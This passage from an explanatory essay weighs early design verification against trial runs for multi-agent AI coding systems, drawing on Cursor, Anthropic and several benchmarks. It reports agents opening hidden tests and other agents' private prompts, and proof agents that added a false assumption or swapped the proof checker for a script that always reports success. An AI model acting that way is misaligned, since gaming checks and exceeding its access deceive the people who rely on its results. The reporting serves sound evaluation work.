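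Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, went through more redesigns. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planning ahead seemed too rigid, so agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file with a lock. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the later versions. In the final one, planners divide up the project and can start further planners, while each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports back. This system wrote most of a web browser in a week, at up to 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour.

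The table lists the main coordination problems in these accounts. The last column is a judgement that neither company makes.

| System | Problem | Response | Could an early check have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research team | 50 subagents for a simple question | Rules in the prompt about effort | Partly: the missing limit is visible, but not how far the agent would go |
| Anthropic's research team | Subagents repeat each other's searches | More detailed task descriptions | No |
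| Anthropic's research team | One slow subagent can hold up the team | Kept for now, because it simplifies coordination | Yes |
| Cursor, equal agents | Agents keep the lock or fail while holding it | Version checks instead of locks | Partly: a model that includes failures would show the others waiting forever |
| Cursor, equal agents | Agents avoid difficult tasks | Separate planners and workers | No |
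| Cursor, work in rounds | The slowest worker holds up each round | One lead agent that plans continuously | Yes |
| Cursor, one lead agent | It stops starting workers and declares success too early | Planners that do no coding | No |
| Cursor, one agent merges all work | Hundreds of workers wait for it | Workers merge their own changes | Yes |

The three problems that were clearly visible in the design were all delays. TLC, Agentproof and APSIS wouldn't have reported them, because a team that waits for its slowest member still finishes. A simple estimate could have helped. If each agent needs the shared file for a third of its working time, one lock limits the team to the output of three agents, however many there are. But to make that estimate, Cursor would have needed to know how long agents hold locks, which it learned by running them.

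The plan that Cursor found too rigid set out the work in advance, and agents that went in the wrong direction couldn't correct themselves until the next round. This is weak evidence against a design check, because the check concerns locks, messages and permissions, and a team with a verified lock order can still change what it builds.

Cursor also decided to tolerate some errors. When every commit had to be correct, one small mistake could stop the whole team, because many agents tried to fix it at once. Letting mistakes through worked better, since other agents soon repaired them. Lin still recommends a final clean-up before release. The browser was a research project not intended for outside use, so mistakes did little harm. Cursor reports no comparison with a design verified beforehand.

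### Coordination measured as it happened

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs by coding teams, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They logged each message and almost every file an agent read or wrote. In one task, the agents held different parts of a single specification. In the other, each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps in a chain of calculations.

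The clearest failure came in an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The instructions required the tax step to pass on an unrounded figure and the next step to round everything once at the end. In the eight-agent teams, different agents handled these two steps, and each knew only half of the rule. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it.

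A reviewer who compared the two instructions could have given both agents the whole rule, but would have had little reason to single out this handover among the seven in the chain. An automatic check of data types would have found nothing wrong, because rounded and unrounded amounts are both numbers. Running the full team exposed the problem immediately. Tests with four agents would have missed it, so a developer who adds agents to a working team needs to test again.

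Several other results would have surprised someone who had only a diagram:

- **Coordinator:** telling one agent that it was the coordinator didn't make messages flow through it, and it didn't reliably improve success. A check that assumes a central coordinator is valid only if software enforces that route.
- **Messages:** in a 16-step task, teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent an average of 21, 47 and 47 messages per run. The largest teams mostly stopped writing to individual colleagues and addressed everyone at once.
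- **Shared files:** making eight agents coordinate through files cut output tokens by about 42% in the shared-specification task, but raised them by about 10% in the chain.
- **Unplanned access:** agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and another agent's private prompt in 129, although nobody had asked them to.

This access could have distorted the results, so Destefanis and Aste repeated some of the shared-specification runs with dummy files in place of the hidden ones. The results for coordinators and shared files held up. They didn't repeat the invoice task this way.

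The study's results also suggest that quick tests can be unreliable. Destefanis and Aste ran many of the set-ups in two batches, with identical prompts and the same model. One set-up averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. With ten runs, a set-up's measured success rate could be off by about 30 percentage points.

### What quick tests miss

Supporters of early verification can point to failures that almost never occur in tests. In the Specula trials, Cheng and colleagues found a deadlock that had been in libgomp, a widely used library for parallel programs, for at least five years. It occurs only if an outside thread finishes its task after all the other threads have started waiting for each other. Once the model checker had found this order, Specula made the deadlock reproducible by adding a pause at the right moment. Testers can therefore also use a checker to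 learn which delays to try.

If an agent team deadlocks in one run out of a thousand, developers would need about 3,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deadlock at least once. At the 19 cents per run that Xia and colleagues paid, those runs would cost about $570, compared with $4.33 for designing and verifying a protocol. The comparison assumes that the model being verified contains the fault.

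Cursor's agents could repair a broken browser, but other teams of agents take actions that can't be undone, such as payments. Developers can simulate such actions first, so building early doesn't have to put real money at risk. A design check is still useful for faults that simulated runs are unlikely to trigger.

### Can AI write a faithful specification?

AI has also made early checks faster and cheaper. Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 to write and check specifications for a system, while some of Specula's developers had previously spent months writing specifications by hand. These savings are useful only if the specification describes the right system.

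*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can specify eleven real systems from their code, ranging from a simple operating system lock to software that keeps data consistent across many servers. It checks a specification's syntax, whether TLC can run it, whether its actions match logs from the real system, and whether it satisfies properties the system should have. Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for the simple lock. For the part of the data store Etcd that keeps its servers in agreement, only 8% of the actions matched the logs.

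SIGOPS, an association for operating-systems researchers, published the team's results for newer models in May 2026. Nearly all the models wrote valid TLA+, but the leading ones still averaged only 46% for matching the logs and 41% for satisfying the required properties. They often reproduced a textbook version of the system. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude's specification kept both, so it could count votes the real system would have discarded.

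Agents that can read the code, run tools and correct their work do better. The table compares the models in the May article with three kinds of agent that Cheng and colleagues tested on five other systems.

| Author of the specification | Actions that match the logs | Required properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, average | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% |
| The same agent with TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% |
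| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% |

These are average scores, so 70% doesn't mean that seven out of ten specifications were right. Specula had to repair its first version for each of the 48 systems it examined. Even a perfect score covers only behaviour that appears in the logs.

A new design has no logs to compare with. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications from plain-language descriptions without running tools. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28% of the time and GPT-5 9%. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the grading required names that the description never mentioned, so it could reject a correct specification. It could also accept a specification of a system that never does anything, if the listed properties only forbid bad states. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*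 (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 mostly older models, and at best 8.6% of the specifications passed the model checker.

TraceFix's problem was easier because its task descriptions already listed the agents, resources and channels. A design that passes verification may still not be what the developer wanted, so someone should at least confirm that the specification allows a normal run.

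Models can now also write some of the proofs that a search can't replace, such as a proof that a design works for any number of agents. In *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 properties of real systems. Some agents tried to cheat. One added a false assumption from which anything follows, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark therefore keeps the specification read-only and rechecks each proof in a fresh environment. A developer who lets agents verify their own team's design should do the same.

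### A rough estimate of what a check prevents

A fault has to get through three stages before a design check prevents the failure it would have caused. It has to be visible in the design, the check has to detect it, and the repair has to hold when the agents run. This gives a simple formula:

share of failures prevented = share visible in the design × share the check detects × share that stays fixed at run time

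The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. The first column describes a fixed pipeline in which code enforces the order of steps and a person approves each payment. The second describes a research team whose lead agent decides during the run which subagents to start.

| | Fixed approval pipeline | Open-ended research team |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the design | 50% | 20% |
| Detected by the check | 80% | 50% |
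| Stays fixed at run time | 90% | 50% |
| Failures prevented | 36% | 5% |

The values are roughly in line with the evidence. In the MAST data, 19% of failures belonged to modes clearly visible in the design, and at most 54% belonged to modes at least partly visible there. APSIS found 84% of the wiring bugs in its test, and the repairs in Xia and colleagues' paired test removed 55% of stuck runs. These figures come from different sets of systems, so multiplying them wouldn't give a real prevention rate.

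Because the shares multiply, a better checker alone would help the research team little. Even if it detected every visible fault, it would prevent only 10% of failures. Enforcing a limit on subagents in code could help more, because the limit would then apply whatever the lead agent decides.

Suppose each system runs a thousand times and 10% of the runs would fail without a check. The check would prevent 36 failures in the pipeline and five in the research team. If the check costs $160, mostly for an engineer's time, it pays for itself when a failure costs more than about $4.50 in the pipeline or $32 in the research team. A wrong payment could easily cost more than $4.50, while a failed search may waste only a few dollars of tokens. This calculation somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because a few test runs would have exposed some of the same faults.

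### Which check suits which system

| Kind of system | Early check most likely to repay its cost | What to learn from trial runs | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline that can pay, publish or deploy | Wiring check after every change, including a search for paths around the approval | Whether reviewers notice bad work | Ordinary code for steps that need no judgement |
| Agents that share locks or equipment | Model checking of locks and messages, including tool failures | How long agents hold each lock | Separate copies, where possible |
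| Large coding team working on separate copies | Wiring check and an estimate of bottlenecks | How well planners divide the work | Fewer agents with larger tasks |
| Research team that only reads | A review of limits on agents, calls and time | Whether subagents search well and avoid repetition | One agent for simple questions |
| Team that writes its own workflows | Automatic check of each workflow before it starts | Whether the workflows suit the tasks | A fixed list of workers |

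Wiring checks take seconds or less, so developers can run them on every version, even one they may soon discard. Model checking takes more preparation, and doing it for each of Cursor's abandoned designs might have wasted effort. A team in Cursor's position could try several designs on copies of the code, then verify the one it keeps before letting the agents deploy anything. For a laboratory instrument or a payment system, model checking should come before the first real run.

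Developers should ask whether they need a connection between agents before verifying it. In 2025, Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and thought most coding tasks had few parts that could truly be done in parallel. Cursor has since run hundreds of agents on one codebase, but its worker agents don't talk to each other. In the invoice task, teams in which one agent owned both the tax and rounding steps didn't need a handover between agents for those steps.

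Combining roles can go too far, though. Cursor's single lead agent had to plan, research, start workers, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random and do the workers' jobs itself.
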